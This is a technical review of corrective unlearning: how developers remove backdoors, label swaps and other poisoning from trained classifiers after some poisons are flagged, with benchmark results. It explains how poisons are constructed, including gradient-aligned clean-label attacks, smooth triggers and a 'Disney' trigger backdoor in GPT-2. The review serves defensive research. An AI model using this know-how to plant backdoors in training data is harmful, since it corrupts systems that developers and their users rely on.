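# Removing the effect of detected training-data poisons: retraining, influence-based updates and corrective unlearning

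## What a developer can do once poisoned examples have been flagged

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data to make the trained model misbehave in a way the attacker wants. Large training sets draw on web pages, user uploads and hired annotators, so an attacker can often plant poisoned data without access to the developer's systems. Much of the research on poisoning concerns preventing or detecting it. A smaller literature covers how to remove the misbehaviour when a developer has already trained a model and then learns that its training data contained poisoned examples.

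Suppose an image classifier is trained on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. Before training, an attacker turned a few pixels white in the bottom right corner of 500 photographs and changed their labels to "airplane". The model classifies ordinary photographs well but tends to label anything with the white patch an airplane. The developer learns of the tampering, has staff inspect a random fifth of the training set, and finds 100 of the 500 altered images. The other 400 are among the 40,000 images that nobody has inspected. This example is based on an experiment in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) that used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of pictures 32 pixels square.

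Each altered image is a *poison*. The 100 that the staff found make up the *flagged set*, and the 49,900 images left after their deletion are the *retained set*, which still holds 400 poisons. Because the staff inspected a random sample, the flagged poisons should resemble the unfound ones, but they may not when the list comes from a tip-off or an automatic detector. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from a single input that the finished model got wrong and works back to the training images responsible.

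### What the attacker may have done

The white patch is a *trigger*, and the behaviour tied to it is a *backdoor*, a learned misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this attack, which later papers call by the same name. The attacker stamps the trigger on some of the training images and gives them a chosen label. In one example, a street-sign classifier reads a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign. Routine validation does not reveal the backdoor because the held-out images carry no trigger. Gu and colleagues considered a malicious contractor who runs the training and can change anything about it, but in the experiments on removal, the attacker controls only the data.

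Any image can be written as a sum of cosine waves, in which slow waves carry gradual changes of colour and fast waves carry edges and fine texture. Photographs have most of their energy in the slow waves. The sharp edges of a patch add energy in the fast ones, where a detector can look for it. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, therefore designed a smooth trigger that avoids the fast waves. They started with a blank pattern and a trained classifier, and repeatedly computed which small change would push images towards a target class. They filtered the fast waves out of each change and added the rest to the pattern. The attacker lays the finished pattern over the whole image and changes the label as before. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) describes a related attack, whose changes people can hardly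 see below a certain intensity.

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that needs neither a trigger nor a false label, and illustrates it with a luggage scanner. The attacker wants the scanner to pass one particular suitcase as safe, and can make faint changes to a small part of the training images. This is called a clean-label attack because a human inspector who looks at every changed image would rightly approve its label.

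Each training example has a gradient, which the training algorithm uses to shift the model's weights and reduce the error on that example. Adding the suitcase image to the training set with the label "safe" would directly train the model to misclassify it, but this would be too obvious. The attacker instead takes images that really are safe and adjusts their pixels to align their combined gradient with the mislabelled suitcase's. The attacker does this by minimising 1 − cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two gradients, computed on a clean model with fixed weights. Ordinary training on these poisons then also moves the model towards classifying the suitcase as "safe". The attacker never alters the suitcase image, so the developer has no pattern to look for, and the damage may be confined to a single input.

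Backdoors and Witches' Brew leave the model's behaviour nearly unchanged outside the inputs they target. An indiscriminate attack, which *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) calls untargeted poisoning, adds enough corrupted data to lower accuracy across a wide range of inputs. Ordinary validation can reveal that something is wrong, but the developer has no separate group of affected inputs on which to check a repair.

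The last kind of corruption may involve no attacker. Annotators who misread their guidelines can label many cats as dogs and many dogs as cats. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, turned this into a test called Interclass Confusion, which swaps the labels of an equal number of training images from each of two classes. There is no trigger, and the model may misclassify any image from either class. A removal method that erases one narrow association, such as the link from a white patch to "airplane", may have nothing so narrow to erase here.

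### Three remedies

The developer can delete the 100 flagged images and train a new model from scratch on the other 49,900. This requires the original data, the training code and enough computing time for a full run, but it guarantees that the flagged images had no part in the new weights. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld likewise write in *Hard to Forget* that retraining removes the data fully but takes a lot of computation. A small image classifier takes little computation to retrain, so the reasons to avoid retraining apply to much larger models, or to services that cannot wait. Papers call this remedy RewoD, EU or exact unlearning, though the last term also covers schemes that limit how much of the data the developer must train on again after a deletion.

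Instead of retraining, a developer can use an influence function, which estimates from gradients and curvature how a model's weights or predictions would change if a given training example were absent. Curvature matters because the same gradient shifts the weights further where the loss (the training error) curves gently than where it curves sharply. The developer computes the predicted shift for each of the 100 flagged images, adds the shifts together and applies the total to the existing model. The result approximates the weights that retraining would have produced. The calculation needs the trained weights, the flagged images and enough of the training data to measure curvature. The exact curvature matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so a network with ten million weights would have a matrix of 100 trillion entries, and in practice researchers approximate it. The updates introduce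 errors, and some schemes with formal guarantees keep a running estimate of the error and retrain fully when it passes a threshold. According to *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024), Marchant and colleagues designed poisons that inflate this error, so that deleting them forces the retraining that the update was meant to avoid. Influence functions can also help detect poisons by ranking training examples by their effect on one bad prediction.

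Approximate unlearning changes the trained model so that it resembles one never trained on the flagged set. Influence updates fit that description too, but most methods under this name don't try to calculate the model that retraining would have produced. One continues training on the retained set and relies on the tendency of neural networks to forget what they no longer see. Another trains the model away from its old answers on the flagged images while keeping its answers on the retained images steady. A more targeted method finds weights that matter far more to the flagged images than to the rest, and shrinks them. These methods usually take a small fraction of the time of full retraining, but they offer no guarantees for deep networks and they need tuning. In their 2024 paper, Goel and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to choose settings, because a setting that keeps overall accuracy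 high may leave the backdoor in place. They settled on a score that gives equal weight to accuracy on validation data and to the share of flagged images whose classification changes.

### A standard inherited from privacy law

Unlearning research developed around privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act, which let people demand the erasure of their personal data, so most of its methods were not built for poisons. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning* that deleting a database record does not satisfy such a demand, because the trained model's weights may still hold details of the person's data. The provider must promptly remove those details too.

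In a privacy case, the person making the request specifies which data to remove, such as forty photographs, and everything else may stay. A model trained from scratch without those photographs is exactly what that person could ask for, so researchers made it their yardstick. The 2022 paper by Goel and colleagues defines the standard formally. Training involves chance, so an unlearning method produces a distribution of possible models. The method succeeds if nobody could distinguish that distribution from the one that some training procedure would produce using only the retained data. The reasoning is that a procedure that never sees the deleted examples cannot pass on information specific to them. Retraining is therefore correct by definition, and the only remaining problem is to get the same result with less computation.

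In the airplane backdoor example, 400 of the 49,900 training images left after deletion still pair the white patch with the label "airplane". They make up 0.8% of the data, against 1% before, and the new model can learn the same association from them that the old one learned from the original 500. Schoepf and Foster (2024) describe this failure in *Potion*: the unidentified poison puts the trigger back into the new model. Retraining still meets the privacy standard, because no trace of the 100 flagged images survives. If retraining restores the backdoor, a method that removed it would do worse by that standard, because showing both models a white patch would distinguish its model from the retrained one.

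Methods that imitate retraining have the same problem. Further training on the retained set, for instance, still shows the model the 400 stamped airplanes left in it. The number of leftover poisons needed to sustain an attack has to be found by experiment, and it may well differ between attacks. Some evaluations don't test for this problem because they assume complete detection. For example, *MUBox* (2025), a framework for comparing unlearning methods, assumes that the model's owner has identified the poisoned data. Goel and colleagues introduced the term *corrective unlearning* for the harder task of removing the harm done by all the poisons when only some have been detected, and tested existing methods on it.

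The developer also wants different behaviour from the model after each task. Some privacy methods push the model towards random answers on the deleted examples, which is reasonable if the aim is to erase what the model learned from them. A developer removing a backdoor wants the model to classify a cat image stamped with the trigger as a cat. Removing poisons should therefore improve accuracy on the affected inputs, while deleting good private data tends to reduce accuracy. Because the poisons aren't private, the developer can also keep and study them.

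A developer who looks at the 100 flagged images will notice the white corner and can search the other images for it. Goel and colleagues accept that a developer who knows the type of manipulation may use a defence made for it, and they restrict corrective unlearning to cases where the type is unknown. Searching by eye is least promising against a smooth trigger or Witches' Brew, because people can barely see the changes to the images. Software might still learn to recognise the remaining poisons from the known ones. But each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and results from learning theory suggest that a few hundred examples may be too few to learn a subtle manipulation in so many dimensions.

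### Measures

The *identified fraction*, written α, is the share of all poisons that were flagged. In the running case, α = 100/500 = 0.2. Papers on detection call this quantity *recall*. Interpreting it also requires *precision*, the share of flagged examples that are poisons. The staff flagged only true poisons, so their precision is 100%. If an automatic detector had instead flagged 1,000 images, 450 of them poisons, recall would rise to 90% and precision would fall to 45%. Deleting the flagged set would then leave 50 poisons in the training data but also remove 550 clean images. Goel and colleagues assume in their 2024 experiments that every flagged image is a poison, while the detection methods in *Delta-Influence* also flag clean images, so results at the same α can come from quite different flagged sets.

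To measure what remains of the attack, the developer stamps the white patch on 1,000 test images, none of them of airplanes. Suppose the repaired model calls 300 of them airplanes, classifies 650 correctly and puts 50 in other wrong classes. The *poison success rate*, the share of attacked test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, is 30%. The *corrected accuracy*, the share of affected inputs that the model classifies by their true label, is 65%. The two need not add up to 100%, because the model can also choose other wrong classes. A model so damaged that it guesses at random would score low on both. Li and colleagues, in *Delta-Influence*, count an attack as removed when the poison success rate is below 5%.

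*Retain accuracy* is the accuracy on inputs that the attack does not affect, in this case test images without the patch. A developer can use it to detect a repair that removes the backdoor by making the classifier much less accurate overall.

The measures apply differently to other attacks. If annotators swapped the labels for cats and dogs, all cat and dog images are affected, and retain accuracy covers the other eight classes. If Witches' Brew has a single target image, each trained model either gives the attacker's answer or does not, so the poison success rate is informative only over repeated attacks. For an indiscriminate attack, there may be no distinction between affected and unaffected inputs.

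Goel and colleagues compare remedies across values of α against the corrected accuracy of a model retrained without any of the 500 poisons. They propose measuring how large α must be for a method to reach a set share of that accuracy, such as 90%.

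## Retraining when only some of the poisons were found

A developer who finds 100 of the 500 stamped images, deletes them and retrains will get a new model with much the same backdoor. Goel and colleagues showed this in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024). They tested retraining and several methods that need less compute, varying the share of poisons the developer had found, and retraining failed to remove the backdoor until that share included most of them. Later methods, such as Schoepf and Foster's, remove far more of the backdoor. Researchers still accept, in papers as recent as *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), that retraining is not a gold standard when some poisons remain unfound.

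### The problem in symbols

Let T be the training data, M the part of it that the attacker altered, and F the flagged set. Goel and colleagues assume that F is a uniform random sample of M, and α = |F|/|M| is the fraction of M that was flagged. Let D be the set of possible inputs that the attack affects. For a backdoor, D contains every image with the trigger, including images the model has never seen. If annotators swapped the labels for cats and dogs, D contains every image of a cat or a dog.

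A corrective unlearning method takes the trained model, T and F, and returns a repaired model. It receives neither M nor D, nor any description of what the attacker did. It has two objectives, both functions of α:

corrected accuracy(α) = P(the repaired model gives x its true label, given that x is in D)

retain accuracy(α) = P(the repaired model gives x its true label, given that x is outside D)

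A method is better if both measures rise faster with α. Both are compared against a model trained from scratch on T without M, the full set of poisons. The privacy standard instead uses a model trained on T without F, which is the same model only when α = 1.

Goel and colleagues can compute corrected accuracy because they planted the attacks and so know D. They acknowledge that the objectives may need to change for attacks where D is hard to identify.

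### The benchmark

Goel and colleagues used three image datasets. They trained a small network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10, the dataset from the airplane example. They used a much larger network, WideResNet-28x10, for CIFAR-100 and PCam. CIFAR-100 has photographs in 100 classes, the same size as those in CIFAR-10, and PCam has microscope scans of lymph node tissue, labeled by whether they show metastatic cancer.

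The backdoor was a BadNets patch that turned 0.3% of an image's pixels white, about three pixels in a CIFAR image. The researchers stamped it on 0.2%, 1% or 2% of the training images (100, 500 or 1,000 on CIFAR) and changed those images' labels to class zero, which in CIFAR-10 is "airplane". For the label swap, they gave half the images in each of two classes the other class's label. The classes were cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and maple and oak trees in CIFAR-100. They did not try the swap on PCam.

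In the main results, the backdoor and the maple–oak swap each involve 1% of the training data. The cat–dog swap involves 10%, or 5,000 images, because smaller swaps had no clear effect. At the same α on CIFAR-10, the swap therefore has ten times as many bad labels as the backdoor, so CIFAR-100 gives the fairer comparison between the two attacks.

The original models trained for 4,000 steps of 512 images on CIFAR-10 and PCam, and for 6,000 steps on CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10, this was about 41 passes over the data. The experimenters then raised α from 0.1 to 1 in increments of 0.1, applied each remedy at each value, and repeated everything with three random seeds. They measured accuracy on test images that no model had trained on.

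### Retraining on a contaminated set

With 1% of the data poisoned, retraining did not weaken the backdoor when the flagged set held less than 80% of the poisons. At 80%, the backdoor still remained, although only 100 of the 500 stamped images were left in the training data, as many as the smallest attack in the study used in total. When the flagged set held every poison, retraining gave the best result of any method. On the label swaps, by contrast, corrected accuracy after retraining rose steadily with α.

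Goel and colleagues plot these results as curves, but Schoepf and Foster, who repeated the backdoor experiments for *Potion*, report averages. On their scale, 100% is the corrected accuracy of a model retrained without any poisons. The poisoned models scored 18% before any repair. Retraining scored 41% on average over both CIFAR datasets, the three poison counts and the ten levels of α. It scored 99.99% when every poison was flagged and 19% when only one image was flagged.

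Few individual runs are close to the 41% average, since the standard deviation is 32 points. A remedy that did nothing up to α = 0.8 and repaired everything at 0.9 and 1 would average about 35%, so the figures are reasonably consistent with a recovery that comes only at high α and rises sharply there.

Ordinary validation does not reveal the failure, because accuracy can rise slightly after retraining. In Goel and colleagues' runs, retraining raised retain accuracy by 0.75 percentage points from 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and by 0.23 points on CIFAR-100.

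### Why the label swap fades and the backdoor stays

The difference comes from what the model learns about the affected inputs from the rest of the training data. In the backdoor case, every training image with the white patch is a poison labelled "airplane". If the developer deletes 400 of the 500, the other 100 still all have that label, and the retained set has no counterexamples, such as a cat with the patch labelled "cat".

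Cats are different because the retained set contains many correctly labelled ones. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of cats, and after the swap half of them are labelled "dog". If the developer finds and deletes half of the mislabelled cats, 1,250 remain beside 2,500 correct ones, and the share of wrong labels among cats falls from 50% to 33%. The share is 17% at α = 0.8 and 9% at α = 0.9, so accuracy should rise gradually as more mislabelled cats are deleted.

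Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, offer a more general account based on regularity, meaning how much the corrupted examples have in common. Stamped images all share a pattern and a label, so a model can learn the association from a few of them and apply it to stamped images it has never seen. Images with random wrong labels share nothing, so a model can only memorise them one by one, and those left in the retained set don't harm its performance on other images. Swaps between two classes lie in between. The team retrained models after each kind of corruption, with 1,000 corrupted images and ten levels of α. Performance at partial detection fell further and more suddenly when the corruption was more regular.

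A side result from Goel and colleagues is consistent with this. When they swapped the labels of far fewer images, the models classified unseen images from the two classes almost as well as before, but still misclassified the swapped training images. A developer who tested only on unseen images would see little effect from such a swap.

### Fine-tuning, Scrub and Bad Teacher

Goel and colleagues chose the lower-compute methods to represent different approaches to unlearning. One of them, Selective Synaptic Dampening, shrinks selected weights without further training, and it removed the backdoor when only 10% of the poisons were flagged. The other three continue training the existing model using the retained set.

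The simplest method is fine-tuning on the retained set. The benchmark calls this CF, for catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned from data they no longer train on. In their 2022 paper, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layers of a network, which was enough to undo a label swap when they knew all the mislabelled images. The 2024 benchmark used a stronger version that updates every layer for 1,000 steps.

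In the airplane example, the 400 unfound poisons would keep reinforcing the backdoor during fine-tuning, and the clean images would do little to remove it. None of the clean images has the patch, so a model with the backdoor classifies them just as well as one without it, and reducing the training error on them doesn't require changing the weights that produce the backdoor.

Scrub makes an active effort to forget. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, by Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), describes it in terms of a teacher and a student. The teacher is the original model, whose weights stay fixed, and the student starts as an exact copy. For any image, each of them outputs a probability for every class, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The method then alternates two kinds of training:

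1. In a forgetting round, the student trains on the flagged set to increase the divergence, so that it stops answering as the teacher does.
2. In a preservation round, the student trains on the retained set to decrease the divergence, and also to predict the recorded labels.

Extra preservation rounds at the end restore any ordinary accuracy lost to the forgetting. Goel and colleagues ran Scrub for 1,000 steps and used the forgetting rounds only within the first 200, as its designers recommend. They also lowered the learning rate, because the method was unstable at the usual one.

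Suppose the forgetting rounds succeed and the student no longer classifies stamped images as airplanes. The preservation rounds then show it the 400 unfound poisons. The teacher still has the backdoor and predicts "airplane" for each of them, which is also the recorded label, so both parts of the training push the student back to the attacker's label. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster likewise attribute Scrub's failure to training on the contaminated retained set after each round of forgetting.

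Bad Teacher, which Chundawat and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses two teachers to train a student model. The student learns to imitate the original model on the retained set and an untrained network with random weights on the flagged set. Because the second network is untrained, its outputs carry no information about the image.

The method goes wrong on poisons in two ways. The original model still labels the undetected stamped images as airplanes, and the student copies those labels. Even when the student follows the bad teacher instead, it learns to guess at random, which gives the correct answer only a tenth of the time with ten classes. Goel and colleagues found that Bad Teacher performed poorly on both the backdoor and the label swap, which they attributed to the conflict between random and correct answers.

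Scrub did better than fine-tuning on the backdoor and worse on the label swap, where it also lowered retain accuracy by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10. In the other runs, the three methods changed retain accuracy by less than a point. For *REM*, Schoepf and colleagues ran the same methods and measured the share of corrupted training images that the model classified correctly afterwards. They averaged the results over random label errors, class swaps and the backdoor at all ten levels of α. A full-sized ResNet-9 classified 15% correctly without any repair, 27% after Scrub, 31% after Bad Teacher, 39% after fine-tuning and 44% after retraining. Two of the three corruptions in that average are label errors, which may explain why Scrub did worst of the four methods.

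### The exception with two labels

On the PCam scans, retraining, fine-tuning and Bad Teacher again did poorly until the developer had found most of the poisons, but Scrub worked well with far fewer. Goel and colleagues had expected this because the task has only two labels. If the attacker's patch makes the model report healthy tissue, Scrub's forgetting rounds push the model away from that answer on the flagged scans. The only other answer is cancer, which is the true label of every scan the attacker mislabelled. In CIFAR-10, a model pushed away from "airplane" could move to any of nine other labels, and Scrub does not steer it towards the right one.

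*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes the same difficulty with plain gradient ascent, which trains a model to increase its error on the flagged images. The backdoor often survives with a new target, so stamped images that the model used to classify as airplanes are now put in another wrong class. The poison success rate falls because the model no longer gives the attacker's answer, but corrected accuracy stays low. Goel and colleagues left plain gradient ascent out of their comparison. In the experiments for *REM*, gradient ascent corrected 52% of the corrupted images on average, more than retraining did, but ordinary accuracy was nearly six points lower, at 86%.

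The two-label explanation accounts for which answer the model switches to under Scrub. It doesn't explain why the model keeps giving that answer even though the preservation rounds on PCam also include unfound poisons with the attacker's label. Perhaps the forgetting rounds generalise better to other stamped scans when there is only one alternative answer, but the experiment did not test this.

### Running times and tuning

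Goel and colleagues give average running times for the five remedies on a computer with one consumer graphics card.

| Remedy | Use of the flagged set | Use of the retained set | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | None | Full training from scratch | 49.9 |
| Bad Teacher | Imitate a random network | Imitate the original model | 33.2 |
| Scrub | Move away from the original model | Imitate the original model and fit the labels | 16.9 |
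| Fine-tuning (CF) | None | 1,000 further steps of training | 10.5 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | Find the weights to shrink | Compare the importance of weights | 1.8 |

Fine-tuning takes about a fifth as long as retraining, and Bad Teacher takes about two-thirds as long. The savings shrink further if the developer must search for good settings. Goel and colleagues tried eight values of one Scrub setting at each level of α. If the table gives the time for a single run, as it appears to, the whole search would take about two and a quarter hours, nearly three times as long as retraining. Retraining is usually practical at this scale anyway. Schoepf and Foster retrained the CIFAR-10 model in 141 seconds on a newer graphics card.

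The search also needs a score for comparing settings. Developers often can't use corrected accuracy, the natural choice, because they don't know the true labels of the flagged images. Goel and colleagues instead use a score that gives full credit for any changed answer on a flagged image, even a wrong one, so a model that relabels every stamped cat as a frog scores as well as one that recognises the cats.

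Schoepf and Foster found two more faults. First, the attacker stamped images regardless of class, so about a tenth of the poisons in CIFAR-10 really are airplanes. A repaired model should still classify them as airplanes, but the score is higher for settings that damage the model enough to change those answers too. Second, the data used to check ordinary accuracy may also contain unfound poisons. A successful repair changes the model's answers on those from the attacker's label to the true one, but each change is counted as an error, so the developer may reject the setting that worked.

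These faults probably do not explain the failures on the backdoor. Retraining, fine-tuning and Bad Teacher had no important settings beyond those of the original training. For Scrub, Goel and colleagues plotted the results for every setting they tried, and none removed the backdoor at low α, so even a developer who knew the true labels could not have picked one that did.

### How much depends on the assumptions

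The flagged set in these experiments is a random sample of the poisons. A developer can obtain such a sample by inspecting randomly chosen training images, but then α is roughly the share of the data inspected. Finding 80% of the poisons this way would mean inspecting about 40,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Inspecting the same share of a training set scraped from the web would be infeasible.

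An automatic detector could reach a high α with less work, but the poisons it misses may all be of one type. Suppose an attacker puts the patch in a random corner of each of 500 images, and a detector recognises it in only three of the four corners. The detector finds about 375 poisons, so α is about 75%, and the 125 or so it misses all have the patch in the same corner. If the same number of poisons were found by random sampling, about 31 would remain for each corner. A developer cannot tell from the benchmark whether the two cases would have similar results.

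Another assumption is that every flagged image is a poison. Goel and colleagues list false positives among the complications they did not study. With retraining and fine-tuning, wrongly flagging a clean image only removes one training example. Scrub and Bad Teacher would harm the model, because they would train it away from a correct answer. PCam, where Scrub did best, has only two classes, so moving away from a correct diagnosis means moving toward the wrong one.

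The attacks used by Goel and colleagues were also simple, a fixed white patch and a label swap. They saw no need for harder ones because existing methods already failed on these. Schoepf and Foster later tried two other triggers, a faint sine wave over the whole image and a patch in a random corner. They used a vision transformer, a different kind of network, on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset. To save time, they fine-tuned an existing network on the poisoned data, so retraining here means repeating the fine-tuning without the flagged images. The figures are averages over α from 0.1 to 1, and 100% again stands for a model trained without any poisons.

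| Data and trigger | No repair | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, fixed patch | 13% | 26% |
| Imagenette, sine wave | 14% | 26% |
| Imagenette, moving patch | 56% | 65% |
| ImageNet, fixed patch | 11% | 40% |
| ImageNet, sine wave | 44% | 65% |
| ImageNet, moving patch | 54% | 71% |

Retraining gained between 9 and 29 points but on average left a good part of the damage in every case, so its weakness isn't limited to the white patch or to small networks. The high starting values in three of the rows suggest that the models had only partly learned those triggers. All six attacks are backdoors with a visible trigger and a changed label, though, and neither paper tested retraining against a clean-label attack such as Witches' Brew, where the unfound poisons may behave differently.

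Finally, the attacker in the benchmark does not prepare for the repair. An attacker would need little preparation to withstand retraining. If 100 stamped images are enough to sustain a backdoor and the attacker expects the developer to find 80% of the poisons, planting 500 would leave 100 in place, although a larger number also makes discovery more likely. The good result for Scrub on PCam looks more fragile. An attacker who knew of the method could stamp the patch on many scans of healthy tissue and keep the correct labels. If the developer flagged these scans too, Scrub would push the model towards reporting cancer in healthy patients.

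## Unlearning when every poison is known

In Goel and colleagues' benchmark, the methods that take less compute than retraining had to train on a retained set that still held poisons. A developer who has found all 500 stamped airplanes has a clean retained set, so the retrained model is again the right standard. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave eight unlearning methods every poison and compared the results with retraining. No method removed every kind of poison tested, though some removed most of the damage from one kind.

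### Eight methods and a tenth of the computation

For the image experiments, the team trained ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes over the data). For text, they fine-tuned the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for ten epochs on 25,000 IMDb film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. They poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data, or 750 to 1,250 images on CIFAR-10. Most results are averages over eight runs for images and five for text.

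Each method could use at most 10% of the original training computation. This limit was ten epochs for ResNet-18 and one for GPT-2. The team took the idea of a cap from Google's 2023 unlearning competition. They consider 10% generous because a tenth of the cost of training a large modern model is still a lot of money.

| Method | What it does to the model |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (GD) | Trains every layer on the retained set |
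| Noisy fine-tuning (NGD) | Does the same, but adds random noise to each update |
| Last-layer fine-tuning (CFk) | Trains only the last three layers on the retained set |
| Last-layer retraining (EUk) | Resets the last three layers and trains them again on the retained set |
| Gradient ascent (GA) | Increases the error on the flagged set |
| NegGrad+ | Increases the error on the flagged set and reduces it on the retained set |
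| Scrub | Moves away from the original model's answers on the flagged set only |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | Shrinks weights that matter far more to the flagged set than to the rest |

### Indiscriminate poisoning

In Gradient Canceling, the indiscriminate attack, the attacker first searches near a clean network's weights for weights that give the lowest possible accuracy. Training stops changing a model when the gradients from all the examples cancel out, so the attacker edits the poisons' pixels until the gradients cancel at these bad weights. If training reaches the bad weights, it stays there. The edits minimise ½‖g_clean + g_poison‖², where g_clean and g_poison are the average gradients of the clean and poisoned images.

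The team put no limit on the pixel changes, because small changes to so few images would have done little damage. They acknowledge that such an attack may be unrealistic. The attack also took about a week to compute.

The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images after ten epochs of each method. Retraining reached 89.24%.

| | 750 poisons | 1,000 poisons | 1,250 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
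| Fine-tuning | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| Scrub | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| Last-layer fine-tuning | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
| Last-layer retraining | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent, NegGrad+ | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Fine-tuning recovered between 80% and 87% of the lost accuracy, and two epochs were enough to bring all three models to about 84%. Scrub recovered between half and three-quarters of it. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that Scrub completely fails against indiscriminate poisoning, which is a stronger claim than their own figures support.

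Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced the model to random guessing. The original table's heading also lists noisy fine-tuning at 10%, but the caption includes only gradient ascent and NegGrad+, so that entry may be a mistake.

Both last-layer methods made the model worse than it was before the repair, probably because the indiscriminate poisons had damaged the earlier layers, which these methods don't change. Slow training of the new layers probably doesn't fully explain the result, because last-layer retraining reached about 89% in ten epochs on models with a different kind of poison.

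### Witches' Brew and a backdoor in GPT-2

For a targeted attack on images, the team used Witches' Brew with 750 poisons. The attack fooled the model on only about 30 of 100 target images. The others can't be used to test unlearning, because there was no misclassification to remove.

Where the attack succeeded, fine-tuning and the two last-layer methods made little or no difference. NegGrad+ never came close to removing the poisons' effect, and Scrub failed completely. Gradient ascent removed part of the effect but lowered ordinary accuracy by well over ten percentage points.

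The failure of fine-tuning extends Goel and colleagues' finding with the white patch. The retained set was clean here, so undetected poisons cannot explain the failure. But as with the patch, the clean images provide little training signal to change the model.

The backdoor in GPT-2 used the word "Disney" as its trigger. The word appeared in 355 of the training reviews (1.4%), and the attacker replaced the correct sentiment of each with a wrong answer. The team checked the 58 test reviews that contained the word. None of the six methods they tried removed the backdoor, but they did not try Scrub or dampening.

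Last-layer retraining had the worst result, with a poison success rate of 100% and ordinary accuracy of 0%. In this experiment, GPT-2 had to generate its answer as text from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words and parts of words). The team suspect that resetting the last layers destroyed the model's ability to generate text. If so, the result is little evidence of whether the backdoor survived.

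### A test with harmless poisons

Pawelczyk and colleagues also designed a poison that causes no misbehaviour at all. Its purpose is to reveal whether any trace of the flagged examples remains in the model. The test works as follows:

1. Choose training images at random. Add a different pattern of random noise, ξ, to each, drawing every value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε. Leave the labels unchanged and keep a record of the patterns.
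2. Train a model on the data, then run an unlearning method with all the noisy images as the flagged set.
3. For each noisy image, take the clean original and compute g, the gradient of the model's error with respect to the pixels. It describes how the error would change if each pixel changed slightly.
4. Measure how closely the gradient lines up with the noise:

   I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖)

The term ⟨g, ξ⟩ is the sum of each value in g times the matching value in ξ. Dividing by ε and by ‖g‖, the length of the gradient, puts every image on the same scale. If the model holds no trace of the noise, g and ξ are independent, and I follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a trace remains, the mean moves away from 0. For text, the team added the noise to the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model.

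In one example with 750 noisy images, the average of I was 0.013 for fresh noise and −0.346 for the noise in the model's training images. After noisy fine-tuning, the average for the training noise was −0.234, so about two-thirds of the effect remained. The paper's general description predicts a positive average, but a negative one makes sense because training reduced the error on the noisy image, so the error should fall as the clean image moves towards it.

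A value of −0.346 would mean little for a single image, because individual values have a standard deviation of 1. But an average over 750 images varies by chance with a standard deviation of only about 0.037, and even the average after unlearning is more than six times that far from zero.

### Why ordinary membership tests miss the trace

Researchers usually check unlearning with membership inference, which tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular example. The simplest version classifies an example as training data if the model's error on it is below a threshold. But a good model also has low error on many images it has never seen.

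In *The Unseen Threat*, for example, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) deleted half of CIFAR-10's airplane images, all of them clean, and trained a classifier to tell training images from test images by a model's outputs. The classifier labeled 77.5% of the deleted images as training images even when the model had been retrained without them.

Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms but also the number of true detections. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that, before any unlearning, the simple test correctly identified only about 1% of the training images when it wrongly identified 1% of unseen images as training data. The test therefore could not have shown whether unlearning worked. More sensitive tests exist, but they can require training hundreds of extra models for comparison.

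The noise test avoids this difficulty because it compares the recorded noise with fresh noise on the same image. An image that is easy to classify is equally easy with either noise, and only the recorded noise could have affected training. The team could prepare the poisons in about half a minute for ResNet-18, and the test requires only one trained model.

The table shows the share of poisons that the test detects when it mistakes 1% of the fresh noise patterns for poisons. A model with no trace of the poisons would therefore score 1%. The results are for ResNet-18 with 1.5% of the data poisoned.

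| Method | Poisons detected | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2.8% | 90.2% |
| Last-layer fine-tuning | 2.7% | 90.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 2.6% | 88.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 2.4% | 85.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 62.1% |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 1.5% | 87.3% |
| Retraining | 1.0% | 89.9% |

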